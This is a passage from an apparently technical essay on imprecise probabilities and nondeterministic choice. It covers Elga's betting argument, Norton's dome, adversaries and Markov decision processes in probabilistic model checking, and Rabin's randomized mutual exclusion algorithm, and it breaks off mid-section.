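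If H has probability p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and bet B has 25p − 10. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and bet B if p is above 0.4, so anyone with a precise probability takes at least one. If p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −5 to 12.5 dollars and that of B from −7.5 to 10. Someone who refuses both bets gives up the guaranteed $5 from taking both, though it seems natural to allow them to refuse either one.

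Elga considers several rules that would prevent this:

- **Use the midpoint.** The person bets as if p were 0.45. But if the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it is odd for it to determine that a $100 ticket on H is worth exactly $45. The rule can also cause losses. With three outcomes and complete ignorance, every outcome has a range from 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 1/2, so the person would pay $1.50 for three tickets that together pay $1.
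- **Narrow the range.** Refusing A changes the range to 0.6 to 0.8, which makes B attractive. But then people would change their minds about the weather merely by making a choice. Someone who puts on a raincoat would become more confident of rain.
- **Make a plan.** Anyone who refuses A also plans to take B, and then sticks to the plan. Elga objects by comparing two situations, one where Sally has already refused A and one where B is the only bet she ever gets. Her beliefs and the money at stake in B are the same in both, so rationality can't require her to take B in only one of them.
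- **Judge the sequence.** Each refusal is acceptable, but refusing both is not. Elga makes the same objection as to plans.

Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Supporters of planning can answer that before the first bet, Sally is choosing among four packages, and the expected value of "both" is $5 higher than that of "neither" under every distribution in her set. If she picks a package and follows it, she never gives up the $5 by refusing both bets. Elga's reply depends on the principle that only future consequences matter once the offer of bet A has passed. Theorists of "resolute choice" reject that principle for reasons unrelated to imprecise beliefs.

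Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga does not establish his conclusion. Lennertz also responds to Elga, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, by developing Sarah Moss's proposal that people with imprecise beliefs identify with a precise belief when they have to act, so they need no new decision rule.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, raises a separate objection, arguing that people who judge beliefs only by their accuracy can't require imprecise beliefs and have trouble even permitting them. For example, complete ignorance about a coin should, by symmetry, get the same accuracy score whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so should a degree of belief of 1/2. If ignorance scored higher, someone with a belief of 1/2 would expect to become more accurate by giving up that belief, which the usual accuracy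 measures rule out. So ignorance scores no better than 1/2. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) extends scoring rules to take account of every distribution in a set. This gives imprecise forecasts their own standard, but someone who cares only about ordinary accuracy has no obvious reason to adopt it.

In July 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* endorsed Elga's conclusion and used it to dismiss an argument, based on imprecise probabilities, that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* defends imprecision by describing a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847. Most people would find the extra digits silly. Elga can agree, because the friend could choose a rounder number, but 0.5 is exactly as precise as 0.50496847.

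### Nondeterminism as unknown odds

Some computer scientists think nondeterministic choices have probabilities that the modeller doesn't know. Reeves and Streader (2011), in *Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism*, write that their approach "dissolves nondeterminism". They cite Tony Hoare's comment that nondeterminism arises from "a deliberate decision to ignore the factors which influence the selection", and infer that further analysis would reveal the probabilities.

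For each nondeterministic choice, their models give one option probability X and the other 1 − X. Because X is unknown, a model's meaning includes the results for all values of X from 0 to 1, which form a set of distributions. For Vardi's input bit, this means leaving the distribution unknown, which gives the same guarantees as using no distribution.

The two approaches can give different results if the model has too few parameters. Hehner's *Probabilistic Predicative Programming* also treats nondeterminism as missing information, but takes the option, not its probability, to be unknown. In one example, Mr Bean wants a matching pair of socks. If the two in his hands differ, he tosses a fair coin to decide which to throw away and draws a replacement, red or blue, from a drawer. The description doesn't specify what determines the replacement's colour.

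Suppose each replacement Mr Bean draws is red with an unknown probability X, whichever colour he has just thrown away. The sock still in his hand is equally likely to be red or blue, so the new one matches it with probability X/2 + (1 − X)/2 = 1/2. X cancels out, and he needs two draws on average. But if the choice is nondeterministic, he might draw the colour he has just thrown away every time and never finish. A model with parameters can allow for this only if it has separate parameters for a red discard and a blue discard. Assuming a single unknown probability is therefore a stronger assumption than listing the options.

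Reeves and Streader also say that repeating the right experiment many times would reveal the unknown probability, but this again works only if the probability stays the same across runs.

### One's own options

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people can't assign probabilities to their own options while deciding between them. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* uses the example of choosing between red and white wine with dinner.

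One argument for the thesis is that bets can't measure such a probability. Suppose a diner slightly prefers white wine to red, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 100 euros if she orders red. She would pay 60 euros for the ticket and then order red, and she would probably pay 90. Because she controls the outcome, her price depends on the prize and on how much she cares about the wine, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to order red. Another argument is that the probability would be useless to her, since she should order the wine she likes better however likely she is to do so.

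Hájek rejects both arguments, along with others about agency, and suggests many possible uses for such probabilities. James Joyce also thinks people can have them. The betting argument may only show that bets are a poor way to measure these beliefs. If the diner ordered red on 19 of her last 20 visits, she can presumably take that into account when judging, as she reads the menu, how likely she is to order it again.

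Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguished a strong version of the thesis, which forbids any probabilities for one's options, from a weak one, which forbids only 0 and 1. In his response, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi considers even the weak version false but still defends the general idea. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version and the best argument for it. Liu and Price relate the thesis to "transparency", a feature of how people think about their own minds. Roughly, the diner answers the question "will I order red?" by deciding whether to order red, so she has no separate prediction to make.

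Even if Spohn and Levi are right, only the diner lacks a probability for her choice, and only until she decides. The waiter can still have one. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers the related claim that onlookers can't always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation. But an onlooker who can't predict an action with certainty may still have a degree of belief about it.

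Inputs, schedules and attacks are mostly other people's choices or not choices at all, so the thesis barely applies to them. It fits angelic choice better, where a programmer picks the option. Savage's theory similarly derives probabilities for states of the world but not for one's own acts, which it treats as a list of options.

### Strategic opponents

An opponent's choice is harder to treat as an ordinary uncertainty, because the opponent may anticipate how the player will treat it. Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if they match. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that a player like Ann should form a degree of belief about Ben's choice from what she knows about him, and then maximise her expected winnings. If she thinks he will show heads with probability 0.55, she should show heads.

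John Harsanyi objected that this neglects what the players know about each other's rationality. If Ben can reconstruct Ann's reasoning, he will show tails and win. Harsanyi wanted to derive the probabilities from the assumption that both players are rational, which in this game gives 1/2 for each side of the coin. The two positions disagree about where the probability of Ben's choice comes from, but both assign one, so their dispute offers little support for the claim that there isn't one.

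Ann also doesn't need a probability for Ben's choice. If she tosses a fair coin and hides the result, she wins with probability 1/2 whatever he does, even if he knows her method. Hehner analyses the Monty Hall game in the same way. A prize is behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks a door at random. The host opens another door that doesn't hide the prize and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. A contestant who switches wins if the first pick was wrong, which has probability 2/3. Hehner's calculation assigns no probabilities to the prize's location or to the host's choice of door.

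If you don't choose randomly yourself, the other person's choice may matter. Halpern discusses a puzzle in which a fair lottery decides which of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be pardoned. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer says "b". If a is pardoned, the jailer could name either b or c, and names b with some probability q. The conditional probability that a will live is then q/(1 + q), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. It equals the original 1/3 only if q is 1/2, and the puzzle gives no value for q.

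These games show how much a player can guarantee without a belief about the other player, but not that such a belief would be irrational. If Ann notices that Ben shows heads 70% of the time and expects him to continue, she does better by showing heads than by tossing her coin.

### Norton's dome and physics without chances

John Norton offers a physical example in *The Material Theory of Induction*. A unit mass rests on top of a frictionless dome. Norton chose the dome's shape so that at distance r from the top, measured along the surface, the outward force is √r. Newton's second law then gives

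d²r/dt² = √r.

The mass can stay at the top forever, because r = 0 satisfies the equation. It can also rest there until any time T and then slide off in any direction without being disturbed, following r = (t − T)⁴/144 from then on. Differentiating this twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is √r, so this motion also obeys the law.

The equation allows every value of T but assigns no probabilities to them. Norton argues that any distribution over T would add new physics. The obvious candidate is the law of radioactive decay, under which the probability that the mass has moved by time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). This law requires a time constant τ, which the dome's physics doesn't provide. If τ is a millisecond, the mass almost certainly moves within 7 milliseconds, and if it is a thousand years, the mass has only a 0.1% chance of moving in the first year.

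Making all times equally likely doesn't work either. Every one-second interval would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal numbers add up to zero or infinity, never to 1. Some mathematicians drop the rule for infinite sums, which allows every bounded interval to have probability 0. The mass is then certain to wait longer than a second. But if we treat 1/T this way instead of T, the mass is certain to move within a second. Norton concludes that from the physics we can say only whether an outcome is necessary, possible or impossible. He also rejects sets of distributions here, as a roundabout way of using probabilities to imitate something that doesn't behave like them.

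The example is highly idealised, and Norton acknowledges that small changes to the dome remove the indeterminism. He replies that indeterminism is normal in systems with infinitely many parts, such as an endless chain of masses and springs, and that general relativity gives no probabilities for what comes out of some singularities.

Richard Dawid raised a different objection. If we built a hundred domes and the mass moved after exactly 16.8 seconds on every one, he argued, we would expect the same from the next. Norton answers that if we are certain of the physics, this is a coincidence, like 20 blacks in a row at roulette, and if we aren't, we should suspect that some other physics is at work. The comparison with roulette is imperfect, because we can infer from the wheel's known odds both that a long run is improbable and that it doesn't affect the next spin. We can infer neither from the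 dome's physics. Nor can we work out from it how surprising the hundred results are, which makes it difficult to weigh against a rival theory.

A Bayesian can accept all of Norton's physics. Someone who is 60% confident that the mass will move within an hour has an opinion about the dome, but hasn't added a law to the physics. Norton rejects such opinions because he wants to measure only the support that the facts provide. The dome is therefore good evidence that a physical theory can leave out chances. It is evidence against precise degrees of belief only for those who already think such beliefs need a basis in the facts.

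Problems can arise when beliefs copy missing chances, as in an example that Dorr (2023) discusses in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, adapted from Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne. A fair spinner lights a lamp when it stops on a white point. The white points form such an irregular set that the lamp's lower chance of lighting is 0 and its upper chance is 1. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that a rational person may have the same range of belief about whether it will light.

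Dorr then adds an ordinary spinner that lights its lamp with probability 1/3, and a fair coin toss determines which spinner you get. The lamp lights in ten of 30 spins. Dorr thinks this should obviously make you more confident that you have the ordinary spinner. But the exact sequence of results has a probability of about 5 in a billion with the ordinary spinner, and anything from 0 to 1 with the strange one. The lower probability that you have the ordinary spinner therefore falls from 1/2 to about 5 in a billion. This is a serious problem for the widest ranges. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, also argues against them, using the common interpretation that a person definitely believes only what holds under every distribution in the set. Neither objection rules out narrower ranges, such as the 1/2 to 2/3 for Vardi's coins.

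### What survives of the philosophical claim

A choice can lack a frequency and, at least in some theories, a physical chance. Whether a rational person can lack a degree of belief about it remains open. Savage's theorem assumes complete preferences, and Elga's argument assumes that past plans don't constrain later choices. People can reasonably reject either assumption. Arguments from vague evidence suggest that imprecise beliefs are permissible, but they don't show that having a precise belief is a mistake.

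A narrower version of the claim, that the evidence may not determine a single probability, is easier to defend. Elga argues that each perfectly rational person has precise degrees of belief, but allows that the same evidence might permit different ones. Under Jon Williamson's principle of "chance calibration", which *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* summarises, if we know only that the true distribution belongs to a certain set, any single distribution in the set's convex hull is a rational belief. For Vardi's coins, one user could give heads a probability of 0.51 and another 0.65, and both would be rational.

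A proof about an algorithm has to serve both users, and averaging their beliefs can misrepresent them. We can apply an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to two input bits. One user thinks that each bit is 1 with probability 1/3, the other thinks 2/3, and both consider the bits independent. On average, each bit is 1 with probability 1/2, but both are 1 with probability (1/9 + 4/9)/2 = 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence would require. The average therefore treats the bits as dependent, which neither user believes. Keeping the two distributions separate preserves what the users agree on. In this sense, the input can lack a probability in a model even if everyone who uses the model assigns it one.

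## Fixing an adversary to obtain a family of probability spaces

Vardi's example has only one nondeterministic choice, and it comes before the coin toss, so two probability spaces are enough to separate the cases. In many systems, nondeterministic choices occur throughout a run, between coin tosses and sometimes in response to them. For these systems, Halpern and Tuttle fix an adversary, so that only probabilistic choices remain, and repeat this for every allowed adversary. *Factoring out* the nondeterministic choices in this way gives one probability space for each adversary.

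### From an adversary to a tree

Parker defines an adversary as a function that takes each possible history, meaning the sequence of states and options so far, and returns one of the options available at that point. Its choice can depend on every past coin toss, but not on future ones.

Suppose a sender gets two attempts to deliver a message, and the adversary picks a channel for each attempt. The better channel delivers the message with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.8, whatever happened before. The sender stops once the message arrives.

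The adversary must choose a channel after each of three histories: the start, a failure on the better channel and a failure on the worse one. With two options for each, there are eight functions. But an adversary that starts with the better channel never reaches a failure on the worse one, so its choice for that history makes no difference. The same holds with the channels swapped, so the eight functions produce only four different behaviours. Stoelinga, in *An introduction to probabilistic automata*, also defines adversaries on histories that they never reach, because this is technically simpler, and gives those histories probability 0.

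Now fix the adversary that picks the better channel and then, after a failure, the worse one. The possible runs form a tree in which every branch has a probability. The message arrives on the first attempt with probability 0.9. It arrives on the second with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and never arrives with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Each figure is the product of the probabilities along one path. The other three adversaries have trees of the same shape with different numbers:

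| Channels picked | Arrives on first attempt | Arrives on second attempt | Never arrives | Arrives in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better, better | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| better, worse | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| worse, better | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| worse, worse | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Under this method, "correct with probability 0.99" means that the probability of a correct result is at least 0.99 in every tree. The sender's system doesn't satisfy this, because only one of its four trees reaches 0.99. The strongest guarantee that holds in all four trees is a probability of at least 0.96.

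To get a single figure, a modeller could treat the choice of channel for each attempt as a separate fair coin toss. Each attempt would succeed with probability 0.85, and the message would arrive with probability 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, which is the average of the four totals. If one coin toss picked the channel for both attempts, the probability would instead be (0.99 + 0.96)/2 = 0.975. Both figures meet a requirement of 0.97, but the probability is only 0.96 whenever the system uses the worse channel twice.

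Flipping a fresh coin for every attempt would also imply that about 97.75% of a large number of messages will arrive. Stoelinga points out that we can't make such a prediction when the choices are nondeterministic. We can't even assume that all sequences of choices are equally likely, because that would already treat the choices as probabilistic.

### Infinite runs

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of a finite history, but many systems never stop. Suppose the sender transmits messages forever, attempting each one once. Any particular sequence of n successes and failures has probability at most 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. Every infinite run therefore has probability 0 under every adversary, so we can't tell adversaries apart by the probabilities of individual runs.

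The solution is to assign probabilities to sets of runs. Stoelinga starts from *cones*. The cone of a finite path is the set of all complete runs that begin with that path, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps along the path. For example, if the adversary picks the better channel first, the cone of the path in which the first message arrives has probability 0.9. These probabilities extend in exactly one way, by a theorem of measure theory, to every event that we can build from cones by taking complements and countable unions.

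The event "at least one message arrives" is the union of the cones in which the first success comes on message 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the adversary always picks the worse channel, these cones have probabilities 0.8, 0.2 × 0.8, 0.2² × 0.8 and so on, which add up to 1. Under any other adversary, the first n messages all fail with probability at most 0.2ⁿ, so the probability that at least one arrives is again 1. The claim therefore holds in all of the infinitely many trees.

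### One choice at the start

The same construction shows how choices made during a run reduce to a single choice at the start, as Rabin and Vardi argued. An adversary is a complete plan, such as "use the better channel, and if it fails, use the worse one". Instead of picking a channel before each attempt, someone could pick one of the four plans before the system starts and let the system follow it. They need no foresight, because the plan includes a response to each outcome. The possible sequences of events and their probabilities are the same as if the person had made each choice when it came up.

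Joseph Halpern and Kevin O'Neill give a formal version in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*. An *adversarial probability system* consists of a set of runs, a partition of the runs into cells, and a probability space for each cell. Each cell corresponds to one initial choice. For example, if an agent follows a protocol p and its opponent follows one of the protocols q₁ to qₙ, cell k contains the runs that p and qₖ can produce together.

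Cells in a partition can't overlap, so a run has to include the initial choice. In the channel example, the message can arrive immediately on the better channel under two different plans, and these cases count as two runs. There are 10 possible sequences of events but 12 runs, three in each of the four cells.

The set of overall distributions that agree with the separate spaces, familiar from Vardi's coins, now has a precise condition. If a measure μ gives a cell D positive probability, then conditioning μ on D must give back the cell's own measure, μ_D. For the channels, choosing μ amounts to choosing four weights that add up to 1, one for each plan. The probability that the message arrives is

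0.99w₁ + 0.98w₂ + 0.98w₃ + 0.96w₄.

Equal weights give 0.9775, and other weights can give any value from 0.96 to 0.99. Halpern and O'Neill use the whole set of these measures rather than selecting one. For example, they define secrecy as a condition that must hold under every measure in the set.

Their definition allows only countably many cells, which means the cells can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the sender transmits forever, there are too many plans to number this way, just as there are too many infinite sequences of heads and tails. To use the definition, a modeller then has to restrict the adversaries. Factoring out doesn't need this restriction because it never puts all the trees in one space.

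The reduction is useful for definitions but rarely for calculations. If the sender transmits ten messages once each, and the adversary sees which have arrived so far, the adversary's plan has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. There are therefore 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, or about 10³⁰⁸.

### Markov decision processes and probabilistic automata

The standard model for these calculations is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a set of states, including an initial state, and each state has one or more options. Each option is a probability distribution over next states. The choice among options is nondeterministic, and the next state is then drawn at random from the chosen distribution.

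*UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a file format that stores the two layers separately, as "choices" and "branches". The channel example has four states: first attempt, second attempt, delivered and lost. Each attempt has two choices with two branches each, and each of the two final states has one choice with a single branch back to itself, for a total of six choices and ten branches. A model with only one choice in every state is a Markov chain, which is purely probabilistic, while a model with only one branch for every choice is purely nondeterministic.

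Researchers in operations research, planning and reinforcement learning also use MDPs, but their options are usually decisions the planner controls. They call an adversary a policy and look for the best one, which is the angelic reading. Someone verifying a guarantee looks for the worst one.

Roberto Segala's *probabilistic automata*, which Stoelinga's paper introduces, have the same two layers but are designed for building large systems out of parts. Each option carries an action label, and two options in the same state may share a label. Stoelinga's example is a channel that loses a bit with probability either 1/100 or 1/200, but nobody knows which. Both options are labelled "send". *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) defines MDPs so that a state and an action together determine the distribution. A modeller using that definition would need two names for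 sending.

The labels determine how components interact. If two components share an action, they perform it together, and their random outcomes are independent. Suppose a sender moves to one of two states with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 when it sends a bit, and the channel loses the bit with probability 1/100. The four joint outcomes then have probabilities 1/300, 2/300, 99/300 and 198/300. If the components have separate actions, either may move first, and the combined automaton includes both orders as a nondeterministic choice.

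Stoelinga also allows adversaries to stop a run at any point. An adversary that stops the channel system before the first attempt reduces the probability of delivery from 0.96 to 0. A useful lower bound therefore requires an assumption that the system keeps running, like the time limit in Lynch and colleagues' result about the dining philosophers.

### Calculating the bounds

To find the lowest and highest probabilities without listing every plan, we can work backwards from the end. This is *backward induction*. If the first attempt has failed, the message arrives on the second with probability 0.8 at worst and 0.9 at best. For the minimum at the start, we assume the worst case later and compare the two channels:

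- **Better channel first:** 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98
- **Worse channel first:** 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96

The minimum is 0.96. For the maximum, we use 0.9 for the second attempt and get 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, so the maximum is 0.99. These are the same bounds as in the table. The amount of computation grows with the number of states and options in the MDP instead of the number of plans, which makes a large difference for the ten messages. An MDP that tracks only whether they all arrive needs 12 states, ten for the transmissions and two for the results.

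The method needs a small change if a system can return to an earlier state, because there is then no last step to start from. *Value iteration* gives the target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then repeats the backward step for all states. Hartmanns, Junges and their co-authors describe it in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026). For the maximum, the update is

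new value of s = maximum over options a of Σ P(s, a, t) × old value of t,

where P(s, a, t) is the probability that option a leads from s to t, and the sum runs over all next states t. For the minimum, we take the lowest sum instead.

In Parker's example, the adversary can keep trying a 0.3 chance of tails before tossing a fair coin. If x is the current estimate of the maximum probability of tails, the next estimate is the larger of 0.3 + 0.7x and 0.5. Starting from 0, the estimates are 0.5, 0.65, 0.755 and so on, the same sequence as before. Taking the smaller of the two numbers instead gives 0.3 and then 0.5, where it stays.

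The adversary that never tosses the fair coin reaches the limit of 1, because tails then comes up eventually with probability 1. This adversary is *memoryless*, meaning it picks the same option whenever it is in the same state. Hartmanns and colleagues cite a result that in a finite MDP, some memoryless adversary attains the highest probability of reaching a given set of states, and another attains the lowest. So the infimum and supremum for this kind of event are a minimum and a maximum.

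Since a finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless adversaries, another method is to start with one and repeatedly improve it. *Policy iteration* calculates the probabilities under the current adversary, switches to any option that is better given those probabilities, and repeats until no switch helps. If it starts with the worse channel for both attempts, the first round switches both to the better channel, which raises the probability to 0.99.

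A third method is *linear programming*, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum subject to linear inequalities. Let x₁ and x₂ be the values of the first and second attempts. The maximum probability comes from minimising x₁ + x₂ subject to

x₂ ≥ 0.9, x₂ ≥ 0.8, x₁ ≥ 0.9 + 0.1x₂ and x₁ ≥ 0.8 + 0.2x₂.

There is one inequality for each option. The solution is x₂ = 0.9 and x₁ = 0.99. The inequalities keep each value at least as high as the value from any option, so minimising removes any excess and gives the maximum.

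### Adversaries that toss coins

The adversaries so far pick one option for each history. A *randomised adversary* picks a distribution over the options instead. Suppose it uses the better channel first with probability q. After a failure on the better channel, it uses that channel again with probability r, and after a failure on the worse channel, it switches to the better one with probability s. The message then arrives with probability

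0.99qr + 0.98q(1 − r) + 0.98(1 − q)s + 0.96(1 − q)(1 − s).

The four weights, qr, q(1 − r), (1 − q)s and (1 − q)(1 − s), are never negative and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the four original totals. It can't be below 0.96 or above 0.99.

The same reasoning applies to longer runs. The adversary can toss all its coins in advance, one for every history that might occur, and write down the results. It then follows an ordinary plan chosen at random, so the probability of any event is an average over ordinary plans. Randomising therefore replaces the original set of distributions with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. Stoelinga cites a proof by de Alfaro that ordinary adversaries are enough for finding the minimum and maximum probabilities of an event.

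There are still good reasons to include randomised adversaries. The environment may be random, and a list of options doesn't rule this out. An implementation may also be random. Suppose a specification allows either channel on each attempt, and a programmer implements it by tossing a fair coin each time. The message then arrives with probability 0.9775, which doesn't match any of the four trees. If those trees were the only permitted behaviours, the program would violate the specification even though it uses only permitted channels.

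Similarly, in Stoelinga's lossy channel, randomising between the two options can produce any loss rate between 1/200 and 1/100. A modeller can also express this range directly with an interval model, which gives a branch a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. Andriushchenko and colleagues' format supports such models.

However, the bounds stay the same only when we consider one event at a time. Suppose we ask whether the system can use the better channel first with probability at least 1/2 and the worse channel first with probability at least 1/2. An ordinary adversary can't satisfy both conditions because it always starts with the same channel, but an adversary that tosses a fair coin to choose the first channel can.

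### Model checkers and their limits

Programs called *probabilistic model checkers* automate these calculations. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main ones for MDPs. The user describes a system and asks, for instance, whether the probability of failure stays below 0.01 under every adversary. The program can also calculate the highest probability of failure and return an adversary that attains it.

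Volk and colleagues demonstrate Storm on a children's board game in which players try to collect all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. A die usually determines what happens next, but one face lets the player pick any fruit, so the model has a nondeterministic choice after that face and only probabilities elsewhere. A version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a short path for the raven has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500.

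Larger models are practical if they have a compact description. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, PRISM can read compact descriptions of models with tens of millions of states in seconds. But when they listed every state separately in PRISM's language, it couldn't read a model with 100,000 states within an hour. Their new format is meant to solve this problem and to let different programs exchange models.

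Concurrency quickly produces large numbers of states. Parker combines two processes with three states each into a system with nine states, one for each pair. Sixteen such processes can have about 43 million combinations of states, and 20 can have about 3.5 billion. Merging equivalent states can help, but it doesn't eliminate this growth.

Hartmanns and colleagues compared the main algorithms on 80 test problems, using four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a 15-minute limit per problem. Linear programming has the best theoretical guarantee on running time, but was usually slower in practice. With Storm, the commercial solver Gurobi gave 47 correct answers, one incorrect answer and no result for the other 32 problems. Storm's ordinary value iteration gave 74 correct answers and five incorrect ones, and failed to finish one problem.

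These errors occur because programs traditionally stopped value iteration when the estimates were barely changing. One of the paper's examples has two long chains of states, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. At each step, the adversary can either move forward, with a 1/2 chance of returning to the start, or jump to the end, with equal chances of winning and losing. The true minimum and maximum probabilities of winning are 1/3 and 2/3. With chains of length 20, both Storm and another program, mcsta, reported 0.247 and 0.500. If "winning" stood for a system failure, a designer who relied on the 0.500 figure would seriously underestimate the worst case.

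Newer versions of value iteration calculate upper and lower bounds on the true value and stop only when the two are close. Two of these, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration, each solved 77 of the 80 problems in Storm with no incorrect results, although only 71 problems had a known answer to check against. Rounding errors can still affect these methods on sufficiently difficult models. Calculating with exact fractions avoids rounding but takes longer. Within the time limit, an exact form of value iteration solved only 25 of the problems, while exact policy iteration solved 50. Exact policy iteration solved more when it started from a good adversary found by ordinary value iteration.

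## What the adversary is allowed to see

Factoring out nondeterminism produces one probability space for each allowed adversary, so the guarantee depends on which adversaries the modeller allows. The adversaries in the channel example could respond to every past event. Many real schedulers and attackers see much less, which can greatly change the guarantee.

### The same options in a different order

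*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* gives the simplest case, a pair of programs in which a fair coin sets x to true or false and an adversary, which may randomise, sets y to true or false. The programs differ only in whether the coin or the adversary goes first, and a short calculation shows why that order matters.

In the first program, let a be the probability that the adversary picks y = true when x is true, and b the probability that it picks y = true when x is false. Both variables are true with probability a/2, and both are false with probability (1 − b)/2, so

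P(x = y) = (1 + a − b)/2.

An adversary that copies x has a = 1 and b = 0, so the variables always match. One that picks the opposite of x has a = 0 and b = 1, so they never match. Other values of a and b give every probability of a match between 0 and 1.

In the second program, the adversary has no value of x to respond to. If it picks true with probability q, the variables match with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is.

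The order matters only because of what the adversary learns. If the coin toss comes first but the adversary can't see the result, it has to behave the same way in both cases, so a = b and the formula again gives 1/2. If it sees a report of x that is wrong 10% of the time, it can produce any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The modeller therefore has to specify what the adversary knows when it chooses, because the list of options alone doesn't determine the range of probabilities.

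### Classes of adversary

Rand and Zdancewic distinguish four levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the adversary knows the program but sees nothing that happens while it runs, so it must commit to its choices in advance. Computer scientists also call this adversary oblivious. Rand and Zdancewic model it by giving each choice command an endless string of zeros and ones that settles the choice each time the program reaches that command. This is more restrictive than choosing a complete plan at the start, because a plan can include instructions such as "pick true if the coin lands heads".

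The next adversary sees the current state, which is the current values of all the variables, and the one after that remembers the whole history. Suppose the first program resets x to false after the toss, and we ask whether y matches the original result. An adversary that sees only the current state finds x = false either way, so y matches with probability 1/2 whatever it chooses. An adversary that remembers the toss can still make that probability anything from 0 to 1.

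The most powerful adversary also knows the future, including the results of later coin tosses. Rand and Zdancewic use it to represent a compromised system. This adversary can force any probability even when it must choose before the toss.

| What the adversary knows | Toss, then choice | Toss, reset, then choice | Choice, then toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Current state | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
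| Whole history | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| History and future | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Programmers normally expect that they can swap two commands that affect different variables. Rand and Zdancewic note that this holds for the weakest and strongest adversaries but not for the two in between.

Even an adversary that commits in advance can make its choice depend on a coin it never sees. Suppose the program tosses a coin to set x, then enters one of two branches depending on the result, each with its own command for choosing y. The adversary can fix y as "true" in the branch where x is true and "false" in the other, so x and y always match. If the program had a single command for choosing y after the toss, they would match with probability 1/2.

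A modeller can also limit the adversary's computing power. *Task-Structured Probabilistic I/O Automata* (Canetti, Cheung and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard scheduler in cryptography as an algorithm with bounded resources that responds to its own view of events. The bound makes no difference if the adversary can see x, because copying one bit takes almost no computation. The adversary can still force any probability from 0 to 1 in the first program and only 1/2 in the second.

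But suppose the adversary sees x only in encrypted form, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. With unlimited computing power, it could try them all and read x. If it can try only 2⁶⁰ keys and has no better method, it finds the right one with probability 2⁻⁶⁸, so it can raise the probability of a match above 1/2 by only 2⁻⁶⁹.

### Rabin's lottery

In the MIT thesis *Randomness versus Non-Determinism in Distributed Computing* (1995), Saias treats the set of admissible adversaries as part of the model, so the analyst has to specify it along with the algorithm. Saias examines an algorithm that Michael Rabin published in 1982, which lacked the fairness Rabin claimed because the scheduler could learn more than he realised.

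The algorithm is for *mutual exclusion*, in which n processes share a resource that only one can use at a time. They coordinate through a shared variable. Without randomness, the variable needs at least n possible values if the algorithm is to keep the resource in use and limit how often other processes can overtake a waiting one. In Rabin's algorithm, the number of values grows only with log n, and is 5,000 for a million processes.

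Rabin used a lottery. Each competing process draws 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, up to a limit slightly above log₂ n. The shared variable records the highest number drawn so far. When the resource is free, the first process to find that it holds the highest number takes the resource, and a new round begins.

With probability at least 2/3, only one process draws the highest number, regardless of how many compete. All m competitors seem equally likely to be that process, so Rabin claimed that each wins with probability at least about 2/(3m), whatever the schedule. With ten competitors, this bound is about 1 in 15.

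The lottery is fair only if processes don't reuse old numbers. Each round therefore has a random label, one of 100 values, and a process draws a new number if its stored label differs from the current one. The two labels match by chance one time in 100, and the process then keeps its old number.

The scheduler sees only which process takes each step and whether that process is waiting for the resource, using it, leaving it or doing something else. It can't see the lottery numbers or the labels. In a passage quoted by Saias, Rabin called the protocol "sufficiently robust to have the desired property of fairness for every schedule". Nine years later, *An Analysis of Rabin's Randomized Mutual Exclusion Algorithm* (Lynch and Saias, 1991) showed that the protocol isn't fair for every schedule.

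### Learning hidden numbers from who wins

A process that takes two steps while the resource is free and still doesn't get it can't have the highest number. The scheduler can use this to work out the hidden values.

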